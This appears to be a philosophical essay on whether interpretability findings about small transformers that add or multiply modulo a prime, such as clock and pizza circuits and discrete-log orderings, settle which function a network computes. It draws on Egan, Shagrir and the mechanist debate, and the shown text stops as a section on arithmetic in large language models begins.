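Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 can be done by adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The powers of 3 repeat after six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, the logarithm of 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabeled. A network that multiplies can use the same circles as one that adds if it arranges the numbers by their logarithms.

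The last row of the table shows why the waves were hard to find. When the numbers are listed from 1 to 6, the values jump around, and a Fourier transform finds all three possible frequencies. When the numbers are listed in order of their logarithms, the values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is a single cosine wave.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* applies this idea to a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, with the same layer sizes and training settings as the network that adds. Four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) stood out in the embedding when the numbers were ordered by their logarithms, while none did in the usual order. Reordering also raised the number of neurons with more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency from 0 to 496 out of 512. The pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of repeated training runs for 113. The order comes from the mathematics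 of multiplication, not from a search for one that made the network look simple. One of the 2024 studies had already derived weights containing the discrete logarithm for a network that multiplies, but hadn't connected them to the waves in trained transformers.

The study includes no ablations, so it shows which waves are present but not whether the network depends on them. Removing frequency 47, the only odd one of the four, would be a good test. Modulo 113, a number c and its negative, 113 − c, have logarithms 56 apart. At any even frequency, that difference is a whole number of turns, so c and 113 − c receive the same score. Only frequency 47 separates them. If the network works as described, it should still find the answer without that frequency, except for its sign.

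### When two formulas both fit

The clock and pizza formulas are so alike that each fits the other's scores well. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap using artificial tables of scores generated directly from the formulas. Each formula's waves explained 0.81 of the variance in the other's table.

One can calculate this number by hand. The pizza formula is the clock formula multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. That factor averages about 2/π over all questions, and its square averages ½. The share of variance that either formula explains in the other is about (2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

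Trained networks show the same overlap. For single circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%, so a researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it.

Even a nearly perfect fit can be misleading. The clock formula fits Yip and colleagues' modulo-59 network almost perfectly, and better than the pizza formula does, even though the network's attention can't do the multiplication that the clock method requires. The clock formula fits better because the network's neurons compensate for the pizza method's weakness.

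Sager and colleagues propose two better tests of the scores. The first measures how much more variance is explained when the pizza's waves are added to the clock's. The gain was 0.19 for the artificial pizza table but at most 0.0012 for their trained networks. The second is distance irrelevance, which was at least 0.976 in the networks they tested this way. Both tests rule out the pizza's pattern of scores, but they don't show how the network produces the scores, because these networks have no attention and still look more like clocks than Zhong and colleagues' clock network.

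A poor fit can also be misleading. In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, the clock's waves explained only 57% of the variance in the scores, yet the fitted formula alone answered every test question correctly.

The clock formula explains 95% of the variance in the modulo-113 network's logits. It could explain only about 81% if the network used a plain pizza circuit, but it could reach 95% if the pizza's neurons compensated. Removing the key frequencies doesn't distinguish a clock from a pizza either, because both circuits depend on them. The best evidence for a clock is the pattern of attention weights that Nanda and colleagues found, but only two of the four heads show it.

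## Whether the network's workings settle which function it computes

Better measurements could distinguish the Clock circuit from the Pizza circuit, because the two do different things inside the network. But even if we knew every weight and activation, we could still doubt which function the network computes. Physical states don't by themselves determine which numbers they represent, so the same workings may fit more than one mathematical function.

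The usual example is a logic gate, an electronic component that takes in two voltages and puts out one. Suppose its output is high whenever at least one input is high:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

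An electronic gate that outputs a high voltage when at least one of its two inputs is high computes OR if high voltages stand for 1. If low voltages stand for 1, the same gate computes AND, because its output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) trace the idea to the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz, who described a similar gate in about 1950.

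Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate this problem from another one. The gate's states fall clearly into two types, and only their interpretation is open. In other devices, the grouping of physical states into types is open too. (Egan's realization mapping does the grouping, and the interpretation mapping assigns the values.)

### Shagrir's argument that content decides

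Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate with three levels. Its output is high (7–10 volts) if both inputs are high, low (0–3 volts) if both are low, and medium (4–6 volts) otherwise. This table leaves out rows that only swap the two inputs:

| Inputs | Output | If only high is 1 | If medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
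| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if medium counts with low, and OR if medium counts with high. The higher voltages stand for 1 either way, so the difference comes from the grouping alone. Shagrir builds an argument on such cases:

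1. One physical system can implement several functions at the same time, as this gate does.
2. When scientists classify a system by what it computes, they may count only one of these functions, and a different one in another context. Shagrir imagines a sensor that implements two functions, one of which serves a visual task. If someone moved it to an auditory task that relied on the other function, scientists would say that it now computes the other one.
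3. Something must therefore determine which function counts. The system's own physical properties can't do so, because they are the same in both contexts.
4. What determines it is, at least in part, the content of the system's states. If low stands for apples and the other two levels for oranges, the gate computes OR. If only high stands for oranges, it computes AND.

On Shagrir's view, a change of content changes the computed function only if it changes which states share a content. If the states stood for green and red things instead of apples and oranges, the gate would still compute the same function. If that is right, Egan can't treat cognitive content as a gloss while treating the computed function as part of the theory proper.

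### How far a causal answer reaches

Shagrir put the problem to Egan using the two-level gate, connected to an arm with a pressure sensor on each side. In one arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. It seems natural to explain the first arm's movement by saying the gate computes OR and the second's by saying it computes AND, although the gate is the same.

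Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts distinguish the two arrangements. The gate's response to each voltage depends on its own organization, and the voltage it receives depends on how the sensors are wired. Someone who knows both can work out when the arm will move without considering what any state represents.

That is correct, and it means the movement can be explained without content, but it doesn't quite settle the choice between AND and OR. The second arm moves only if both sides feel pressure, so it stays still if either side is free. This is AND if pressure and movement count as 1, and OR if freedom and stillness do. The wiring doesn't determine which description to use, and neither does Shagrir's appeal to content, since "this side is free" is as good a content as "this side feels pressure". Both descriptions state the same fact about the arm, so leaving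 the choice open leaves none of its behavior unexplained.

Egan's reply doesn't discuss open groupings, which are harder. Causal connections outside the three-level gate sometimes help settle the grouping. If an arm moves only when the output is high, that is a reason to group medium with low. But Shagrir points out that the arm might move a lot on a high output, a little on a medium one and not at all on a low one. Someone would then have to decide whether a little movement counts as movement.

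One could say that the gate computes the three-level table, and that AND and OR are coarser descriptions of it. Shagrir objects that two sensors doing the same job in the same way would then count as computing different functions if one had a spare level.

Egan's schema suggests a better answer, because it ties the function to a capacity that someone wants to explain. In another of Shagrir's examples, a device's low output stands for apples and its other outputs for oranges, but its arm moves only when the output is high. Describing the device as computing OR helps explain how it sorts fruit, and describing it as computing AND helps explain how it moves its arm. Both descriptions are true. Shagrir concludes that when we want to explain the sorting, content fixes what the device computes. But content may only determine which question we are asking. Once someone has asked about sorting, the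 links between kinds of fruit and voltages are enough to show that OR is the useful description.

### Presidents instead of numbers

Facchin argues that the problem affects every device that computes, because someone can always construct another function that fits the device. Suppose an adder accepts numbers from 1 to 9. If we read each number as the US president with that place in the sequence, the adder computes a function on presidents, in which Jackson (7th) and Harrison (9th) give Lincoln (16th).

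Looking at a larger part of the machine doesn't settle which function it computes. Connecting a NOT gate to the output of an AND gate makes a device that computes "not both". If the labels 1 and 0 are swapped throughout, the same device computes "neither", and this swap is possible however many parts the machine has.

A device's workings can settle which function it computes without settling which state stands for which value. A NOT gate turns each of its two states into the other, so it computes NOT whichever state stands for 1. Fresco and colleagues count the function as determinate for this reason. Facchin still sees a problem for Egan, because nothing determines which state represents "true".

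According to Shagrir, Egan's 2025 book dismisses deviant readings as non-explanatory because mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organization behind a capacity. This argument works well against the function on presidents. People can follow that function only by turning the presidents back into numbers, so it fails the test of prior understanding. However, the modulo-113 network has alternative readings that mathematicians understand well. Two kinds of renaming produce these readings, and both are derived from arithmetic rather than found by experiment.

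### Multiplying every label by 14

Suppose a network adds modulo 113 under an interpretation mapping I, so that whenever the states p₁ and p₂ together cause p₃,

I(p₃) = I(p₁) + I(p₂) (mod 113)

Multiplying both sides by a fixed whole number u gives

uI(p₃) = uI(p₁) + uI(p₂) (mod 113)

The new mapping, uI, therefore also meets Egan's condition. Because 113 is prime, each symbol still gets its own label unless u is a multiple of 113.

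With u = 14, the symbols for 60, 90 and 37 become 49, 17 and 66. The old sum was 60 + 90 = 37 (mod 113), and the new one is 49 + 17 = 66. The addition table is the same as before, but the key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found are not:

| Frequency under the old labels | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency under the new labels | 1 | 54 | 11 | 3 | 36 |

A step of 1 in the old labels is a step of 14 in the new ones, so an old frequency k becomes the new frequency k′ that satisfies 14k′ = k (mod 113). For example, 42 becomes 3, because 14 × 3 = 42. Similarly, 35 becomes 59, which is the same frequency as 113 − 59 = 54.

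With equal weights on the five waves, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right one under the old labels and 2 away under the new ones, but their scores are the same. There are 112 possible multipliers, counting 1, and u and −u give the same frequencies, so the network has 56 equally good lists of key frequencies. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of relabeling to give neurons a frequency of 1, so that they can compare neurons that looked different. A single relabeling can't turn all five frequencies into 1.

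The network's one-hot inputs give no reason to prefer the usual labels, because they don't show which numbers are neighbours. They would give a reason if the network received each number as a single quantity, such as a voltage proportional to it, because the usual labels would then follow the order of the voltages and the new ones would scramble it.

Training doesn't favour the usual labels either, if the random starting weights treat all symbols alike and the training questions are a random sample. Each of the 56 frequencies should then turn up equally often over many training runs. A strong preference for low frequencies, for instance, would mean that something in the set-up had treated the symbols differently.

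### Turning addition into multiplication

The other kind of renaming changes the function itself. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that anyone can read an adder as a multiplier by taking each state x to stand for 2ˣ, since 2ˣ × 2ʸ = 2ˣ⁺ʸ. Slide rules work this way, since the user multiplies two numbers by adding the lengths that represent them.

Discrete logarithms make the same trick possible in modular arithmetic. Renaming the numbers 0 to 5 as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7, turns a network that adds modulo 6 into one that multiplies modulo 7. For example, 3 + 4 = 1 (mod 6) becomes 6 × 4 = 3 (mod 7), which is correct because 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The other 35 pairs of inputs work the same way.

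The modulo-113 network can similarly be described as multiplying instead of adding. Modulo 227, exactly 113 numbers other than 0 are squares, and the powers of 4 run through all of them before repeating. So if each number a is renamed as the remainder when 4ᵃ is divided by 227, the same network multiplies these squares modulo 227. For example, 112, 2 and 1 become 57, 16 and 4, so 112 + 2 = 1 (mod 113) becomes 57 × 16 = 912 = 4 (mod 227).

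Multiplying the labels by 14 changes the values but not the function, like swapping the values of a NOT gate. Renaming the numbers as powers does change the function, just as swapping the values turns AND into OR. The problem of open groupings doesn't arise for this network, at least at its inputs and outputs. With a modulus of 6, one could group the numbers into even and odd, which would turn addition into XOR. No such grouping works for 113. Suppose two different numbers, d apart, were in the same group. Adding any third number to both would have to give answers in the same group, so every pair of numbers d apart would share a group. Because 113 is prime, steps of d reach every number, so all 113 would be in one group.

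### What every renaming leaves alone

Whatever their names, the 113 symbols form what mathematicians call a cyclic group. One symbol changes nothing when the network combines it with another. Combining any other symbol with itself repeatedly produces all 113 and then returns to the start.

Structuralists about computation hold that a system's causal structure alone determines what it computes. On their view, the network really computes the cyclic group, and "adds modulo 113" is one of many names for it. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (Doherty and Dewhurst 2022) defends structuralism against an objection from the philosophy of mathematics. Replacing every integer with its negative leaves addition unchanged, so 1 and −1 have the same place in the structure. If numbers are only places in a structure, it seems to follow that 1 = −1. The same reasoning would make the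 binary digits 0 and 1 identical. With a modulus of 113, it would make all 112 nonzero numbers identical, since multiplying every label by a suitable number can put any of them in the place of any other.

Doherty and Dewhurst answer the objection by rejecting the assumption that things with the same structural properties must be the same thing. They draw on the mathematician David Hilbert, who saw a theory as a scaffolding of concepts whose basic elements people can interpret as they like. A structure can have 113 different places even if no description of the structure picks out any particular place except 0. The objection has little force against the network in any case, because the network's embedding matrix holds a separate list of weights for each symbol.

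A better objection is that the cyclic group alone explains very little, because a table of all 12,769 answers has the same structure, and so would a network that had memorized the table. The explanation has to include how the network reproduces the structure internally, but this doesn't require number labels either. The network places its symbols around five circles so that combining two symbols adds their angles, and this is true however the symbols are renamed. Although the circles' frequencies depend on the labels, some relations between their angles hold under every renaming. For example, a symbol's angle on the circle with the old frequency 42 is three times its angle on the circle with the old frequency 14.

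Fresco and colleagues would probably find this answer too modest. They argue that the explanation "AND or OR" predicts a system's behavior but is less informative than choosing one of them, and that scientists should look for further facts, such as what the neighbouring neurons do. The modulo-113 network has no neighbours, and its questions come from a program that people wrote, so anyone looking for further facts would have to look to those people.

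### The trainers' labels

Nanda and colleagues decided which symbol stood for 37 and graded the network's answers by addition modulo 113, which may be enough to make addition modulo 113 the function it computes. On the account in Shagrir's book, designers and users can fix the representational content of artifacts such as laptops, and the same could apply to a trained network. Curtis-Trudel offers a way to reach the same conclusion without appealing to content, by holding that a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme. On this view, it is a fact relative to the trainers' labels that the network adds modulo 113 and that its key frequencies include 14, though different statements would be true relative to other labels.

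The trainers' purpose can't explain how the network gets its answers, though. Suppose another team wanted to multiply squares modulo 227 and gave each square the one-hot vector that Nanda and colleagues gave to its exponent. If both teams sampled the same questions and started from the same random weights, they would train on identical data and end up with identical networks, even though they described the task differently.

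Egan uses the same kind of argument against cognitive content, in the case of Visua and its duplicate on Twin Earth. If the difference between edges and shadows belongs to the gloss, so does the difference between the number 37 and a square modulo 227. Egan can easily accept this, seeing little point in asking what such states really represent. But Egan also treats mathematical content as essential to a computational theory. To keep both claims, Egan would have to say that the structure the function shares with all its renamings is the essential part, and that the particular numbers are a convenience for the reader.

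## Whether the modular-addition network meets Egan's standard

If we keep the trainers' labels, we can test two claims about the modulo-113 network, that it adds modulo 113 and that it composes rotations. Composing rotations means taking the points for a and b on a circle, for each key frequency, and producing the point at the sum of their angles. The claims fit together in Egan's schema, in which a system computes x by computing y in context z. In that schema, the network adds modulo 113 by composing rotations in a setting where doing so gives the right answers. The two claims do not do equally well on the five tests.

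### The function the trainers chose

"It adds modulo 113" passes four of the tests easily. The symbols for 60 and 90 make the network score 37 highest, and the same pattern holds for nearly every pair, so the causal mapping holds. People understood modular addition long before anyone built the network, which is why Zhong and colleagues consider mathematical tasks useful benchmarks for interpretability. The function also predicts the answers to about 8,900 questions held out of training, and it sets a standard by which 38 would be a wrong answer to 60 + 90.

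The remaining test is whether the function can be linked to the capacity. In Egan's example of an animal seeing the outlines of objects, the capacity is seeing the outlines, and the function that part of the brain computes is the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Here, the capacity and the function are both addition modulo 113. The schema therefore gives "the network adds modulo 113 by adding modulo 113", which is true but doesn't explain the capacity.

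The function can still explain other things. Egan says that identifying a function answers a "what-question" about a device. Someone who found the trained network with its 113 symbols unlabelled would learn a lot by discovering that it adds. A modular adder can also explain what a larger device does. For example, a calendar program can work out that 100 days after a Tuesday is a Thursday by adding modulo 7, which gives the right day because weeks have seven days. This fits the schema because telling the day is a different capacity from adding. The modulo-113 network isn't part of any larger device, so this kind of explanation doesn't apply to it.

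### Composing rotations

The rotation claim is about what happens inside the network, so its causal mapping has to hold there too. The embedding supplies the points for a and b, and ten weighted sums of the neurons' activity supply the coordinates of the combined points. The match is close but inexact. For a true rotation, the two products that make up cos(w(a + b)) must be equally strong. At frequency 52, Nanda and colleagues measured strengths of 60.5 and 65.5, and

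60.5 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 65.5 sin(wa) sin(wb) = 63 cos(w(a + b)) − 2.5 cos(w(a − b))

The network therefore mixes the wave it needs with an unwanted wave in a − b that is about 4% as strong.

People clearly understood the identities for adding angles before finding them in the network, since they are in school textbooks. What people know about these identities also applies to the network. For example, anyone who knows the network's five frequencies can work out, without running it, that the strongest wrong answers should be 16 away from the right one.

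Whether the formula can predict the network's scores is less clear, because Nanda and colleagues analyzed all 12,769 questions and left none for a fresh test. However, they had little freedom to fit the formula, because the embedding shows which frequencies to try and they could adjust only the strengths of the five waves. A researcher could estimate those strengths from a few questions and predict the scores for the rest. The same kind of formula, with other frequencies, also worked for four more networks.

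The rotation function provides a standard for identifying mistakes inside the network, even when the final answer is right. But a mismatch normally counts against the proposed function unless something has disturbed the system, and nothing disturbs this network. It produces the same small deviations every time it receives the same question. Removing these deviations from the neurons' activity lowered the network's already tiny loss, which is one independent but weak reason to call them errors.

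The last test requires an ecological component. The closest thing the network has to an environment is a table of 12,769 pairs of symbols, with the answers that the trainers count as right. Two facts about this environment explain why composing rotations leads to success. Each symbol always stands for the same number, and the right answers start again from 0 at 113, which is also where the steps around each circle return to their starting point. If the trainers had wanted ordinary sums instead, the same rotations would have given the right answer for only 6,441 pairs, the ones whose sum is below 113.

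Egan's ecological facts are usually discoveries about nature. In Shimon Ullman's 1979 theory of how people see the shape of a moving object, the visual system finds the only rigid shape that fits three views of four points. This works because most objects, with exceptions such as jellyfish, keep their shape as they move. The network's ecological component has no such exceptions, because the trainers defined which answers are correct and the rest can be proved. The rotation claim meets Egan's standard, but the network's environment contains nothing except the task.

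### A table of answers and an unfinished network

A device could store all 12,769 right answers and look up the one it needs. The description "it adds modulo 113" would fit this device just as well as it fits the network. The device's input states would cause the right output states, anyone who had seen a few hundred answers could predict the others, and a corrupted entry would be a mistake.

The claim that the network composes rotations distinguishes it from a lookup table only if the causal mapping has to cover internal states. Someone could label each symbol with an angle instead of a number, and the table would then match pairs of angles with their sums. By Egan's basic definition of computing a function, the table would compose rotations for those 113 angles. But nothing between its input and output corresponds to a point on a circle. Distinguishing the two therefore requires the algorithms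 and structures that Egan lists as parts of a full theory.

The two devices also break differently. Corrupting one entry in the lookup table spoils one answer. Corrupting the network's embedding for 60 can affect all 225 questions that include 60, and damaging the neurons for one frequency weakens the lead of the right answer on nearly every question. The rotation function predicts this pattern. (The network isn't the more economical device, since it has about 227,000 weights and the lookup table has 12,769 entries. Only its description is short.)

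The other comparison is with the same network after about 1,400 epochs, when it had memorized its training questions and hardly used the waves. A person who saw only its answers to those questions would conclude that it adds, and would then mispredict its answers to most of the others. The trainers would mark those answers as mistakes, but nothing had disturbed the network, so the mismatches show that it was computing a different function. A network doesn't necessarily compute the function its trainers chose to grade it by.

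For the next 8,000 epochs, only one of the two claims was true, because part of the network was composing rotations but the network as a whole could not yet add.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this change as a move from rote memorization to "principled understanding", in which a model has a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs. One sign of such understanding is success on cases the model hasn't memorized. This test distinguishes the finished network from the same network earlier in training, but not from the full lookup table, because the table already contains every case.

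| Test | Finished network adds | Finished network composes rotations | Lookup table adds | Lookup table composes rotations | Early network adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mapping | Yes | Yes, closely | Yes | Not internally | Mainly for training pairs |
| Prior understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers, not damage | No |
| Right and wrong outputs | Yes | Yes, weakly | Yes | Answers only | Only by the trainers' grading |
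| Link to the capacity | Empty | Yes | Empty | No | No |

The result for prior understanding is the same in every column. Prior understanding depends on what people know about a function, so it isn't evidence of whether a particular device computes that function.

### The mechanists' requirement

Egan's main opponents, the new mechanists, would recommend looking inside the network. They include the philosophers David Kaplan, Carl Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini, and they hold that a model explains a capacity only to the extent that it reveals the capacity's causes. As Egan reports, Kaplan made this precise in 2011 with two conditions. The variables in the model must correspond to identifiable components, activities and organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. Kaplan argues that without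 these conditions, we couldn't tell a model of how something happens from a model of how it might happen.

Egan's counterexample is the system that holds the eyes still. People can keep their eyes on one spot for 20 seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain must remember where the eyes are pointing. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about the velocity of each eye movement and adds them up over time, which makes it an integrator. If the eyes move 10 degrees right, 4 degrees left and 3 degrees right, the total is 9 degrees right. A separate network uses the total to control the eye muscles.

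Every unit in the integrator connects to every other, and any of them can receive the incoming signals. An eye position is represented only by the state of the whole network, not by any single unit or smaller group. After each signal, the activity settles at a new point along a line of stable states, each corresponding to a different position. Egan argues that the state of a whole network isn't one of its components, so the integrator's output fails Kaplan's first condition, and the second then fails too. Yet calling the network an integrator seems to explain how the eyes stay still. Egan says that if the mechanists drop the demand for components, they are asking only that some physical system carry out the computation, which nobody denies.

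Mechanists might be able to defend their view with a more flexible notion of a part. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) allow a variable in a model to correspond to a set of variables in the network. In one of their examples, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 exactly when the inputs are equal, so the pair represents whether the inputs are equal, although neither neuron does so alone. The model counts as an abstraction of the network if interventions on the sets have the effects that the model predicts. One could treat the eye-position network's whole state at each moment as a variable that depends on its previous state and the latest signal.

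Finding that a model's variables correspond to a system's parts means less when theorists have more freedom to define those parts. Geiger and colleagues, who also discuss redescribing a system with an entirely new set of variables, warn that loose rules about mappings could lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

### Two kinds of evidence in one network

The modulo-113 network meets Kaplan's conditions better than the integrator does, though not perfectly. Most of its neurons fall into separate groups by frequency. The frequency-14 group, for example, is a real component of the network, and its activity gives the combined point on the frequency-14 circle. But the point's two coordinates are different weighted sums over the same neurons, so neither coordinate has a component of its own. The embedding is more like the integrator, because all five circles share the same list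 of 128 numbers. Kaplan told Egan in correspondence that only some of a model's variables have to map onto components, and the network meets that standard.

Both camps can therefore accept the rotation account, so its success doesn't show which of them is right about what makes it explanatory. To find out, we need cases with only one of the two ingredients. The weight formula corresponds perfectly to the network's parts and causes, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about why the answers are right. The formula for the final scores is familiar, and it shows why the right answer wins and which wrong answers come closest. But it can't show whether the network multiplies waves or averages points, because both methods can produce nearly the same scores.

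Egan holds that details of the hardware make an explanation more likely to be true but don't give it its explanatory force. This view is plausible for facts that depend only on the function. Egan defends it against the philosopher Colin Klein, who argues that discoveries about one kind of system often don't carry over to others that share its label. For example, knowing that tempering makes steel less brittle doesn't help us much in understanding brittle glass. Egan replies that facts about addition carry over from a calculator to a brain, even though facts about circuits may not. Similarly, the reason for using several frequencies applies to any network that scores answers with these waves, however it computes them.

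A lookup table would give the same answers as this network, so the answers alone can't show how the network adds. Mapping the function to the network's internal parts determines which explanation is correct, rather than just making an already complete explanation more probable. The familiar function then lets people draw conclusions from that explanation.

### Kepler's laws and ablation

A formula can fit a system that doesn't compute it, as Kepler's laws fit the motion of the planets. Kaplan and Craver call such descriptions phenomenological models, and the mechanists might say the same of Egan's mathematical functions. Egan replies that someone who gives a function-theoretic explanation also claims that the system produces the regularity by computing the function.

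This reply states the difference but doesn't show how to detect it. Detecting it matters for neural networks because a Fourier transform can describe any list of numbers as a sum of waves. Removing frequencies from the scores (ablation) provides some evidence of the difference. Suppose a lookup table gives the right answer a score of 1 and all others 0. Its scores contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Removing the five key frequencies would lower the right answer's score to 0.91 and leave every wrong answer below 0.09, so the lookup table would still get every question right. Removing even one key frequency from the trained network's scores considerably worsens its performance.

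However, this ablation changes only the final scores, and it would do the same damage to a lookup table that stored a copy of those scores. Ablating the neurons' activity alters an earlier step in the computation, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The temporary silencing had also disrupted other parts of the brain. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a part performs and predict which quantities an intervention will and won't change.

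For the modulo-113 network, one could move the point for 60 on the frequency-14 circle to where 61 sits, leave the other four circles unchanged, and ask for 60 + 90. If the network composes rotations, the frequency-14 wave should shift by one answer and the other four should not move. If all five waves had equal strength, their total at 37, the correct answer, would fall from 5 to 4.71, and their total at 38 would rise from −1.97 to −1.68. A plain pizza circuit would also shift the wave, but would weaken it from 0.63 to 0.29 of its full strength, because the points for a and b would be closer to opposite sides of the circle. The experiment would therefore test what the circles do as well as whether the network needs them.

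### How close the match has to be

Kirchhoff's objection to Egan could apply to the network's rotations, since they are only approximate. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff compares the Laplacian of a Gaussian to the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas molecules don't interact. Nobody concludes from the law that real molecules don't interact. Kirchhoff argues that we likewise shouldn't conclude that the brain computes an idealized function just because the function is useful for modelling the brain.

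The two philosophers continued the argument in the comments below the reply, taking as their example a calculator that adds 53 and 47. Kirchhoff objected that the circuits contain no numbers, and that a device that adds only under an interpretation doesn't really add. Egan asked what else adding could be for a physical system, beyond having a causal organization that people can interpret as addition. Kirchhoff answered that it must also be true that the system computes that specific function. In *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff accepts that a computer can approximate the Laplacian of a Gaussian to any chosen precision, and denies being committed to the view that no physical system computes. Kirchhoff maintains only that we have no evidence that brains compute.

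The objection is weak against the claim that the network adds modulo 113. Unlike ordinary addition, this function has only 12,769 possible input pairs, and a network can get all of them right. The objection is stronger against the claim that the network uses rotations, because exact rotations apply to every angle and the network's rotations are slightly inaccurate.

Egan accepts approximate matches but doesn't say how close they must be. A reasonable test is whether the system keeps the capacity when we replace its internal states with the function's exact values. The modulo-113 network passes this test. Its accuracy didn't change when Nanda and colleagues replaced most of its neurons with their formulas, and its loss on test questions fell by about 80% when they replaced its logits with a sum of five exact waves. Nobody can yet make such replacements throughout a brain, which may be why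 the dispute about brains is harder to settle.

How much error is acceptable might depend on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a maxim that researchers can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Someone who needs a guarantee about a network's behavior will want a closer match than someone who wants to steer it roughly. An error that never changes an answer seems small enough for explaining how the network adds.

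### Whether adding is a cognitive capacity

Egan denies that the planets compute Kepler's laws, partly because the solar system has no cognitive capacity that needs explaining. If adding modulo 113 isn't a cognitive capacity either, the same reason might seem to count against saying that the network computes.

Egan's own examples suggest that a system doesn't need a mind to pass the five tests. Egan says that a hand calculator literally computes addition, and few people would credit a calculator with cognition. The tests do require a standard of success, which the planets lack but the network has, because its trainers set one.

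*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* counts the network's circuit as an example of the highest of its three levels of understanding. The network acquired its method through training rather than being programmed with it. But a calculator also has a general procedure that works for a whole class of inputs, so having such a procedure can't be enough to make a device's adding cognitive.

A better reason to be cautious about using the network as a model for theories of the mind comes from Egan's distinction between the capacities of a person and those of mechanisms inside the person. People see edges, and their visual systems compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian. A theory has to explain how the mathematical capacity contributes to the personal one, which is the hardest step in explaining vision. The network has no such step, because both of its capacities are mathematical and a theorem connects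 them. It does show that the schema can work when someone has checked every step.

### How philosophers of interpretability classify the explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements. Its explanations must be about the network itself rather than a larger system that uses it, refer to real things inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. The rotation account fits this definition well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Nanda and colleagues' work as evidence that networks sometimes learn genuine algorithms. They would call "It adds because its trainers wanted an adder" a telic explanation, because it appeals to a purpose instead of a chain of causes.

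They also distinguish behavioral faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activity at each layer. A lookup table can be behaviorally faithful to the modulo-113 network but not explanatorily faithful. Many of Egan's neuroscience examples would not meet the stricter requirement, because nobody knows their intermediate steps.

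Neither requirement mentions a familiar function. Familiarity enters their account because the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its audience already has. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a list of virtues for choosing between explanations. One is being hard to vary, which means that small changes to an explanation make it less accurate or needlessly complicated. The rotation account also does well on this virtue, since leaving out one of the five frequencies makes the predicted scores much worse and adding a sixth brings little benefit.

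Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also classify interpretability as a search for mechanisms in the sense that Craver and others use. But they reject the assumption that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues compare networks to living things, which biologists study as molecules, cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any one level as the real mechanism. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

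The modulo-113 network gives some support to this pluralism. Grouping its neurons by frequency shows what each group contributes to the answer, and dividing the network into attention heads and neurons shows where the multiplication happens. "It adds modulo 113" may be enough explanation for someone who uses the network as a component in a larger device, but someone who wants to predict the effects of damaging it needs to know about the circles and the groups of neurons.

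## Arithmetic and counting inside large language models

Unlike the modulo-113 network, which only adds, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text. It picks up arithmetic because text contains sums, dates and tables. Researchers have examined the insides of several language models and found that they also use sines and cosines. These waves account for less of what happens than in the modulo-113 network, and it is often unclear how the models combine them.

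A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 361. Most studies use sums in which both inputs and the answer are single tokens, so the model produces the whole answer in one step.

### Rough size and remainders

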